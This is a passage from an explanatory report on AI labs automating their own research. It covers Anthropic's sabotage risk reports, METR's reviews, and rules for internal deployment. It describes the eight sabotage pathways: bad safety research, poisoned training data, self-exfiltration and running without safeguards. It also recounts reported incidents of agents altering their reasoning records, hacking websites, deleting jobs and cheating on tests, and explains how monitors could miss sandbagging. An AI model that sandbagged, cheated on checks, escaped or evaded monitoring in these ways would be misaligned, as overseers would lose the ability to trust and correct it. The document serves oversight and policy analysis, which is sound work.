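Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 0.7, the next takes 14.8 months, so progress slows. With r = 1, it takes 12 months again. With r = 1.2, it takes 10.4 months, and with r = 1.9, it takes 6.4. In these last two cases, each later doubling is shorter than the one before it by the same proportion.

The paper's central estimates for r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research, according to Dong's *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If AI research became fully automated and similar returns continued, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

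Both conditions are doubtful. The estimates of r come from years when researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results, which would make r lower than it was in the past. Full automation is also some way off. The paper's own evidence is that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% five months earlier. That rise is rapid, but the first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to hand over, and METR's results on judgement suggest that the last quarter will be the hardest. Chan and his co-authors are aware of both difficulties but think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome them.

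If it does, they expect large benefits in science and industry, but also extreme risks. Society would have less time to prepare for AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks. A company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one, and the mere prospect of this could provoke an international conflict. People might also have little or no oversight of the research and permanently lose control of the resulting systems.

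The paper recommends that governments get better information through auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI does and whether it takes part in high-stakes decisions. It also recommends that they prepare emergency plans for AI-driven disasters and ways to slow or stop the process, such as a limit on how fast capabilities grow.

One can agree with the request for information without accepting the five-week figure. Even if progress only doubled in speed, a lab's staff would have half as long to understand each model before it helped to build the next.

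### The decisions left to people

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much faster a job becomes when only part of it speeds up. If f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Models can do 80 hours of it ten times faster, and the other 20 hours are human decisions, such as which idea to pursue, whether a result is real and whether to train a larger model. Then the accelerated share f is 0.8, its speedup s is 10, and the overall speedup S is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. The project now takes 28 hours, and human decisions still take 20 of them, so their share of the time rises from 20% to 71%.

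| Share of the work done by models | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 98% | 10 times | 8.5 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |

Making the models ten times faster again raises the total speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Giving them half of the remaining human decisions, at their present speed, raises it to 5.3. A lab that has already automated most of its research therefore gains more by handing over decisions than by building a much faster model. If a competitor hands over those decisions first, it finishes its projects 47% faster.

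People can also respond by hurrying. If they spend 10 hours instead of 20 on the same decisions, the project takes 18 hours, a speed-up of 5.6 times. The lab could still correctly say that people make every important decision.

OpenAI's description of its own research matches the first row of the table quite well. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

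Some limits on how much a model can speed up AI research have nothing to do with people. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. The essay attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more data. If a project that models have sped up still spends most of its time waiting for chips, a lab gains little by removing the people. Staff can also work on a second project while the models are busy with the first, so the lab's total output can rise more than the speed of any one project. Both points weaken the pressure to hand decisions over to models, but working on several projects also gives each person more decisions to make.

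The remaining decisions are the ones models are worst at and people find hardest to check. METR's staff could recognise that none of the AI-designed tests was useful because they build such tests for a living and had time to look. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, tries to estimate how much output people would have to supervise if AI research were automated, and the volume is a problem even if each piece of work is good. A lab that can't keep up will be tempted to have models supervise other models, which doesn't work well yet. Gioino reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had tried to alter records of their own reasoning, and that Chan called the AI tools investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable."

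Dario Amodei has proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next, which would restore some of the lost human time. But a lab doesn't have to keep people involved in everything. It could reserve two of the 100 hours for decisions that a successor would inherit, such as which model writes its data, what the scoring rewards and whether the finished model may start on the next one. The project would then go 8.5 times faster, compared with 10 times faster under full automation. The lab would lose about 15% of its speed, provided the people involved know which decisions to keep and two hours are enough to make them properly.

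## How large developers and reviewers judge the risk to be

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to add up the risk from these channels, in a series of risk reports issued since October 2025. In them, it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic expects a substantial share of that risk to come from use inside the company, because staff there give a model its most powerful tools first and sabotage there could do most to change the course of AI development. This view is nearly the opposite of the idea that a confined model can do little harm, although Anthropic rates the total risk as small.

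| Published | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report as practice for duties that Anthropic expected to have later. The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and the June rating from the system card for Mythos 5. As thezvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so readers can tell from the August change which way Anthropic's opinion moved but not how far.

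### Eight routes to a catastrophe

The February report lists eight pathways by which a model could make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by half. Each leaves behind something that makes a catastrophe easier to cause, such as a safeguard that doesn't work, but isn't a catastrophe in itself. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest step would be, and how much reassurance monitoring gives.

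| Pathway | What it runs through | Misbehaviour needed | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, many times over | Research and beliefs | Frequent, simple | Weak |
| Spoiling a few important safety experiments | Research and beliefs | Rare, difficult | Moderate |
| Leaving weaknesses in the company's software for a later model to use | Code | Rare, difficult | Moderate |
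| Putting harmful examples into a later model's training data | Training data | Occasional, fairly difficult | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of the company and running elsewhere | Escape | Rare, difficult | Moderate |
| Running inside the company without its usual safeguards | Loss of oversight | Occasional, difficult | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | That developer's research and code | Varies | Moderate |
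| Steering decisions in a major government | Officials' beliefs | Frequent, fairly difficult | Weak |

Perfectly confining a model would stop it from escaping, but not from producing bad research, flawed code or poisoned training data. A model can sabotage another developer or a government only if outsiders use it, so Anthropic left both risks out of its April assessment of Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use. Four of the six remaining risk pathways involve the developers' own research, code and data.

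The ratings don't cover all of a model's influence. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update excludes "honest mistakes", and according to thezvi the August report does too. A duplicate filter that mistakenly discards thousands of accident reports would therefore not count, however much damage it did. A model could have a large influence on its developer, some of it harmful, and still be rated "very low".

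### How the August report adds up the risk

In August, Anthropic set its argument out more formally. It calls a step in a model's processing misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example as unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's constitution. It then sorts misalignment in three ways:

- It is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown.
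- It is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only in narrow conditions that testers could plausibly miss.
- It is severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

The risk is then the sum of three parts:

risk = known + unknown severe pervasive + unknown severe context-dependent

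Each part is a product:

chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic gives verbal ratings instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would cause | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
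| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm as low | Rated together with chance as low | Low |

In most known cases, a model cut corners or got around a restriction to finish its task. Anthropic considers these cases undesirable but far from catastrophic.

thezvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. A second difficulty is that the factors are not independent. Most of them rest on what Anthropic lists as its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine deliberately the methods staff use to evaluate and control them. If that claim is wrong, several factors rise together.

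If there is a 1% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the resulting harm, the expected harm is 0.3% of what such a model could do. If the model is good at acting covertly, testers are more likely to have missed the misalignment, so the chance might be 5%. Monitors are also more likely to miss it later, so safeguards might fail to prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 4.5%, fifteen times as large.

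Anthropic's evidence that its models have weak covert abilities comes mainly from tests, in which the models do badly at complex reasoning they don't write down, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. But a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in such tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic admits that it could be wrong about covert abilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

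The total also depends on two claims about what the three parts leave out. The first is that the eight pathways represent the danger well enough. METR agreed in its review of the February analysis, but thezvi argues that a company that prepares for eight listed dangers has shown little about how it would handle a ninth. The second is that there is little risk of a person or a model deliberately engineering misalignment, for instance by tampering with training data.

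### Model 2 and the higher rating

Anthropic raised the rating in August as a precaution, mainly because of an incident in testing rather than this calculation. In late July, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading, records that the models acted against real people or organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published, and it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

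That last position is hard to defend, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi makes this point and is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", though he still thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely.

The August report also revealed Model 2, which is only used internally. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. So the model's internal-only status doesn't by itself mean Anthropic found it too dangerous to sell. Anthropic tried it in a few places with better controls before letting staff at large use it.

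Overall, Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It is 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, which thezvi puts at about a month of progress. The gap is wider on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores understate what all three can do. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

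A general index can therefore understate how much a model matters to its developer. Model 2 is a small step forward by the usual measures, but it is clearly better at the lab's own work, where a model has the most opportunity to influence research, code and later models.

### The case that the influence is small

Anthropic's best argument for rating the risk low is that serious sabotage would require a skilful, consistent and patient model, and nobody has found such a model. Anthropic made this argument most fully in February, for Opus 4.6.

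A model trying to sabotage Anthropic would have to avoid obvious slips, keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, and judge correctly which work the company monitors. Opus 4.6 made too many visible mistakes to do all of this reliably. A handful of clear attempts would be enough for Anthropic to withdraw the model, modify it, or watch it much more closely.

The checks therefore don't have to be very good. If they catch only 5% of attempts, independently of one another, the chance of catching at least one is

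1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. That comes to 92% for fifty attempts, but only 14% for three. The argument is strong against a campaign that needs many recognisable acts of sabotage and weak against one that needs only a few.

Many people also see Anthropic's research. In February, no critical part of it commonly relied on Claude without frequent human participation and review. Researchers try not to depend heavily on any one experiment, and they investigate a result further as they come to rely on it. Engineers can repair most damage to research if they find it reasonably quickly. Poisoned training data is harder to undo, but it would have to get past filters and spot checks. Its effects on the successor would also have to go undetected in later audits, which Anthropic expects to be better than today's.

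There are also several reasons to doubt that the models have hidden goals. Earlier Claude models have worked for huge numbers of people without showing signs of any. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the models usually did so inconsistently across settings or readily admitted to lying when pressed. One model with an implanted objective confessed to it so easily that the researchers had to train it intensively not to. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score its training tasks for whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and no task it scored got more than 18 out of 100. In UK AISI's simulations, no model began sabotage unprompted.

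All of this is good evidence against a long-running secret plan, but weaker evidence against isolated harmful acts, which don't require a lasting goal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that leading models in high-stakes simulations sometimes secretly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. A model might do the same in a lab under the wrong combination of circumstances, even if it had no goal before that conversation began.

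Some of the reasons for Anthropic's rating have also weakened since February. Anthropic said then that it would have to reconsider the rating if models did nearly all the important work in some critical safety or security function and no human expert routinely reviewed that work in enough depth. It has not reported reaching that point, but an automated Claude reviewer now reads every code change, and thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most code reviews. In its April update, Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up from its predecessor than previous models had been. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them tolerable for Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models."

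### Where METR agreed and where it didn't

METR has examined Anthropic's reasoning more closely than any other outside group. To review Anthropic's sabotage analysis of Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR says it had to change only the wording of one minor point about how the model was trained.

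METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also agreed that five of the eight pathways contributed little risk. For the other three, it only "mostly" agreed:

- slightly bad safety research
- poisoned training data
- steering a government's decisions

Anthropic's case on these three relies heavily on its alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations meant to reveal bad goals. METR thought that evaluation awareness made the assessment too insensitive to be relied on so heavily.

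METR's own tests gave it another reason for doubt. On a set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. Cheating on a programming task is minor, but METR thought that if Anthropic's assessment could miss behaviour like this, it might have missed other things. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment, and METR recorded its own view of that claim as "Uncertain". The August report relies even more on a similar claim about more capable models.

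One of METR's questions revealed a problem with a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic had published a worryingly high score, then told METR that the experiment had flaws and the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more concerned that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

METR was harsher about a different part of the February report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it if relying solely on Anthropic's evidence.

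The survey of 16 employees was one weakness. Another was that Anthropic argued only that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR points out that progress might already be dangerously fast if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction. METR eventually accepted the rating, but based its decision on its own tests and the model's public record. After months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a whole field of research.

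### Evidence that an internal model can't supply

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities (METR, 2026). In both reviews, METR relied partly on evidence that exists only because Anthropic released the model.

An internal-only model has no record of public use. Once a model is public, many people try it for purposes its developer never thought of, and some look for faults and publish what they find without asking permission. Inside a lab, fewer people use the model, they work in similar ways for the same employer, and the employer decides what outsiders hear.

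The value of a clean safety record depends on how likely a serious flaw was to show up. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of such a flaw before anyone uses it. If a few weeks of public use would reveal the flaw 70% of the time, seeing no problems in those weeks lowers the chance to 3.2%. If the same period of internal use would reveal it only 20% of the time, seeing no problems lowers the chance to 8.2%. These figures are invented, but whatever the true ones are, a clean record deserves less trust when there were fewer observers.

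Customers don't ask a model to write its successor's training data or to test the next Claude, so public use could fail to reveal a fault that appears only in such work, however many customers there are. Work inside the lab is the more relevant test for sabotage of research, code and training data, even though fewer people are watching.

Anthropic can still learn something about an internal model from similar public models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and has been in general use since June 2026, and Model 2 is only a little more capable. If Anthropic trained them in similar ways, the public record of Fable 5 gives indirect evidence about Model 2. This works only while internal and public models remain similar. If a lab stopped releasing its best models, each new one would differ more from anything the public had tried.

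The 2025 pilot report gives some idea of what a case without a public record would look like, because it left out most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release so that the same analysis could cover later models. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the remaining evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that required long, reliable and concealed effort, but less about one-off acts. This gap is significant for a model that can alter an important experiment in an afternoon.

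Anthropic also published the August rating without a formal outside review. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of the report, had not done so. The first rating to cover Model 2 therefore depended almost entirely on evidence that Anthropic had gathered and judged itself.

### Slow work that nobody can call sabotage

Anthropic's argument is weakest for the pathway in which a model does slightly bad safety research. The model would only need to write a few extra bugs, pursue a weak idea for too long or misinterpret an ambiguous result, and do so often. Each lapse would look like the mistakes that staff see every day. Anthropic concedes that when the incentive and the method are both obvious, a model might underperform without reasoning about it in writing, so monitors would have nothing to find. It relies mainly on its belief that the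 model has no inclination to do this.

Comparing the model's results on different kinds of work is of limited help in detecting sandbagging. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of ordinary research tasks but only 55% of safety tasks. A lab would need about 1,500 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, it would not know the reason for the difference, because safety tasks may be harder. Anthropic says that research areas differ so much in difficulty and in the software they use that it isn't confident such a comparison would reveal sandbagging.

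In February, Anthropic thought that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. This is an upper limit on how much the model could slow the work without being caught, and there is no evidence of a slowdown that large. But at that limit, a safeguard that should take three months would take a year. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured in November, models would by then handle tasks about ten times as long as when the work began, compared with 1.8 times after three months, and the lab would have stopped using the models the safeguard was built for.

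Models could also underperform on safety research without intending to. Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming and machine-learning tasks that a computer can check. It expects some of that skill to carry over to safety research, but in February it did not train directly on safety-specific tasks. Models could therefore improve faster at building AI than at making it safe. thezvi suspects that something like a lack of motivation already makes models' work worse to some degree, and that the company is less likely to catch this than conscious sandbagging. He doubts that the effect is large enough to be a serious problem yet.

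### Whether anyone would see the harm

Much of Anthropic's case is that staff and monitors haven't noticed serious misbehaviour and probably would have if it had occurred. But several episodes from 2026 show how much can go unnoticed.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

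In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources and were outside the company's automated monitoring. One of the helper agents it started deleted many other jobs. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic learned of this from the missing jobs, not from a monitor. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

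The third episode concerned the risk of people misusing models, but its lesson also applies to models misbehaving. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for eleven months, and the same setting stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so staff saw no warnings. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but retroactively raised its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low".

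The absence of known incidents is fairly good evidence that models aren't destroying things inside Anthropic, because somebody eventually notices damage such as deleted jobs and hacked websites. It is much weaker evidence that models aren't distorting what Anthropic's researchers believe, because a safety experiment that wrongly comes out negative leaves only a plausible report. Anthropic said in February that it had put only modest effort into checking how reliably staff report bad behaviour, and that it was not confident it would learn of every important kind.

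Anthropic had tested parts of its automated monitoring, but not the whole process from a model's action to a human response. METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% of use to nearly all of it. Wider coverage would help catch conspicuous acts. For research, planting harmless faults would be more useful, as a lab could do with code. These could include altered results and deliberately half-hearted work. Anthropic could then publish the share of these faults that its staff and monitors find. If they found most of them, a year with no detected incidents inside the lab would be real evidence that the risk is low.

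## Rules for using models inside the lab

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it on April 7, 2026. A law that applied only at release would have required nothing of the company in that time, while staff were already writing code with the model and acting on its analyses. If a safety test on April 7 had found a serious fault, Anthropic could have withheld the model, but it would still have had to review six weeks of code and research.

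Checks at release come too late to prevent harm that a model can cause inside the lab just because an employee trusts it. Stix and colleagues call policymakers' focus on external deployment a "serious blind spot". They found that in some other industries, rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides often limit who may handle them inside the organisation that develops them.

A rule that depends on release also never applies to a model that stays internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2. People who write policy proposals have only recently adjusted to this. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* centered on testing before release. By November, according to Parekh, he wanted a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.

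What matters most about any such rule is whether it takes effect before developers rely on a model or only afterwards.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws as substantially identical. Both require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

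The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A code of practice explains how companies can comply, but it binds only those that sign it.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan that covers internal use | California, New York | Standing duty |
| Review safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally" | California, New York | Before wide use |
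| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | California, New York | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | California | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models | EU code | In a report due before the model goes on the market |
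| Report a serious incident | EU code | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The review of safeguards is the only duty in the table that falls just before most staff start relying on a model, but it is weak. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company that promised a brief review and carried one out would have complied. Because the review is required only before the model is used "extensively", a small team can also use it first, and ten people producing training data with it could have more effect than a thousand drafting emails.

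The quarterly summaries may arrive only after a model has been announced. If a company reports every 90 days and a model is used inside the lab for 42 days before its announcement, starting on any day with equal likelihood, there is a 53% chance (48 ÷ 90) that the whole period falls between two reports. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they make it available to somebody else.

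The laws also set a high bar for what counts as a risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A filter that quietly drops accident reports from the training data probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a year of slightly bad safety research, although either could make a later catastrophe more likely.

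SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident comes closest to covering deliberate steering. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty to report these incidents is useful, but a company can only report deception it has noticed.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

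European law might reach further, but whether the AI Act covers a model used only by its developer is still an open question. Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides.

The main argument that the Act covers models used inside a lab is that it applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves. It also applies to organisations based in the EU that use AI systems, and to systems whose output is used there. A lab with engineers in Dublin or Paris might therefore fall under the Act even if it sold nothing in Europe.

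The Act is less clear about general-purpose models. Under one of its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, the duties for such models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Writing training data for the next commercial model may not qualify, because it seems fairly essential to a product.

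However, two exemptions may cover models used inside the lab. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A lab could argue that the first exemption covers a model it uses only for AI research, and that the second covers everything it does before a release.

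The first exemption is hard to apply to the models discussed here because it requires research to be a model's "sole" purpose. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data as well as for research, and the results go into products. The exemption fits an experimental model that three researchers study for a paper much better. The second exemption ends once a company puts a model into service, so it depends on the original question of whether internal use counts as putting a model into service.

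The code of practice only partly closes the gap. Its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. Signatories must consider whether a model can automate AI research, and must protect against sabotage by models. These duties could apply before staff rely on a model. However, a company doesn't have to describe how it has used a model until the model is about to go on the market. If staff have used the model for months by then, the description comes after they began relying on it, and for Model 2 it might never be due.

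### Reporting what a model is used for

Charnock and colleagues would base reporting on what a model does, whether or not outsiders can use it. Their "privileged tasks" are those that materially affect a developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining the core systems. Reporting would therefore cover a public model that writes training data but not an unreleased one that only drafts emails. This is a better criterion than release, because whether customers can use a model makes little difference to the code it writes for the lab.

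Companies would report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. They would report after any significant change in use, and at least every 90 days. The most important items include how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public models, which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them.

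Such reports would reveal some channels much better than others:

| Channel | What a report would reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading staff | The model's scores on persuasion tests | Whether a conversation changed a decision |
| Tests and records | That models help to run or grade evaluations | Which repair to a test raised a score |
| Research | Which kinds of research models do, and how long they work unsupervised | Good projects that staff dropped, and false negative results |
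| Code | The share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | How many faults the expert overlooks |
| Successor models | That a model produces training data, and which models are related | Which habits pass to the successor |

Persuasion is the hardest influence to capture in reports because it needn't involve a task. An executive who asks a model whether a worrying test result matters hasn't assigned it any of the jobs on Charnock's list, but the answer could determine whether a release goes ahead. Reports would work best for code and training data, where a company can count the model's contributions.

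The 90-day reports would mostly describe reliance that had already begun. Delaney and colleagues propose reporting earlier, whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the company would argue that the deployment is safe and assess whether a model or an employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. If the company had to finish the report before giving staff access, this would provide a check in advance, though only on deliberate harm.

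Outsiders would have trouble verifying either kind of report. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. That is plausible for a number such as the share of changes reviewed, but less so for a reassuring judgement that nobody can test. Charnock and colleagues also mention METR's concern that a duty to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely. For example, a lab might choose not to plant faults to see how many its reviewers catch, because it would have to publish the result even if it was embarrassing.

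### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

A company can act earlier than a regulator because it knows when a model is ready for use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use, when most employees can't yet rely on it, and another before release. Anthropic's 24 hours of testing on Mythos Preview served the same purpose as the first review. The company has since postponed the full internal deployment of another frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

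OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues for starting even earlier, by requiring a lab to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

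Reviews between stages leave a gap at the beginning, because researchers can take up a model's ideas during the research stage, before anyone has approved it for wider use. The safeguards at that stage mainly prevent escape. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures do not undo the influence of an idea that a researcher has already read and believed.

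The company also reviews its own model, under its own deadlines, with test results that models may have helped to produce. Stix and colleagues recommend a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment decisions, access limited to staff who need it, and a system card written before internal use and shared with selected staff and government agencies. A board would be worth having if its members had no stake in when the model launches. Outside assessors would provide greater independence.

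### Assessors with a desk inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

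A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

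Embedded assessors can see much more than outsiders could before. Charnock and colleagues note that earlier in 2026, METR produced the first risk assessment to cover the most capable internal models of several companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). But an assessor who stays in the building can learn things that no periodic report would contain, by asking engineers how closely they read an agent's code or asking a manager what the model wrote before a difficult decision. This makes embedded assessment the best available way to detect persuasion, provided that employees speak freely.

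Limits on publication matter even without a veto. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up in November, the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing the reasons for it. A delay could be similarly harmful, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the lab has used that model to build the next one.

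Assessors can see reliance building up before it does harm, but they have no power to stop it. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct, so the comparison with banking overstates the assessors' power. Amodei's November proposal would go further than either company's current arrangement. Parekh reports that it would require testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block a model's internal training as well as its release.

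### Waiting before the next model

The new idea in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The speed limit is narrower:

1. A lab finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than its existing ones.
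2. A waiting period starts, perhaps of 60 to 90 days.
3. During that time, the lab may not use the model to improve the next generation. It can continue that research with older models.
4. When the period ends, the new model may join the work.

Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without people, but could in the near future. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the wait would "prevent it from accelerating out of control." Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version, which Amodei says it may lengthen. The company has also delayed pre-training its next model from November to at least January. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

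The wait costs less time than it appears to, because research continues. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, the lab spends *w* days on work that the new model would have sped up to *w* ÷ *s* days. So

delay = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
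| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The lab therefore gives up little by waiting when a new model is a modest improvement and a lot when it is a leap, which is when people most need the time. If each new model helps build the next, the rule also limits how fast this loop can run. A 60-to-90-day wait allows at most four to six rounds a year. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so it would restrain only an extremely fast loop.

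This is the one rule here that makes developers wait a fixed time before relying on a finished model, but it covers only one kind of work. Anthropic's version lets staff use the model for safety and security research from the first day. That gives safety work a valuable head start, but a model with a hidden fault could distort safety research before anyone has had time to find the fault.

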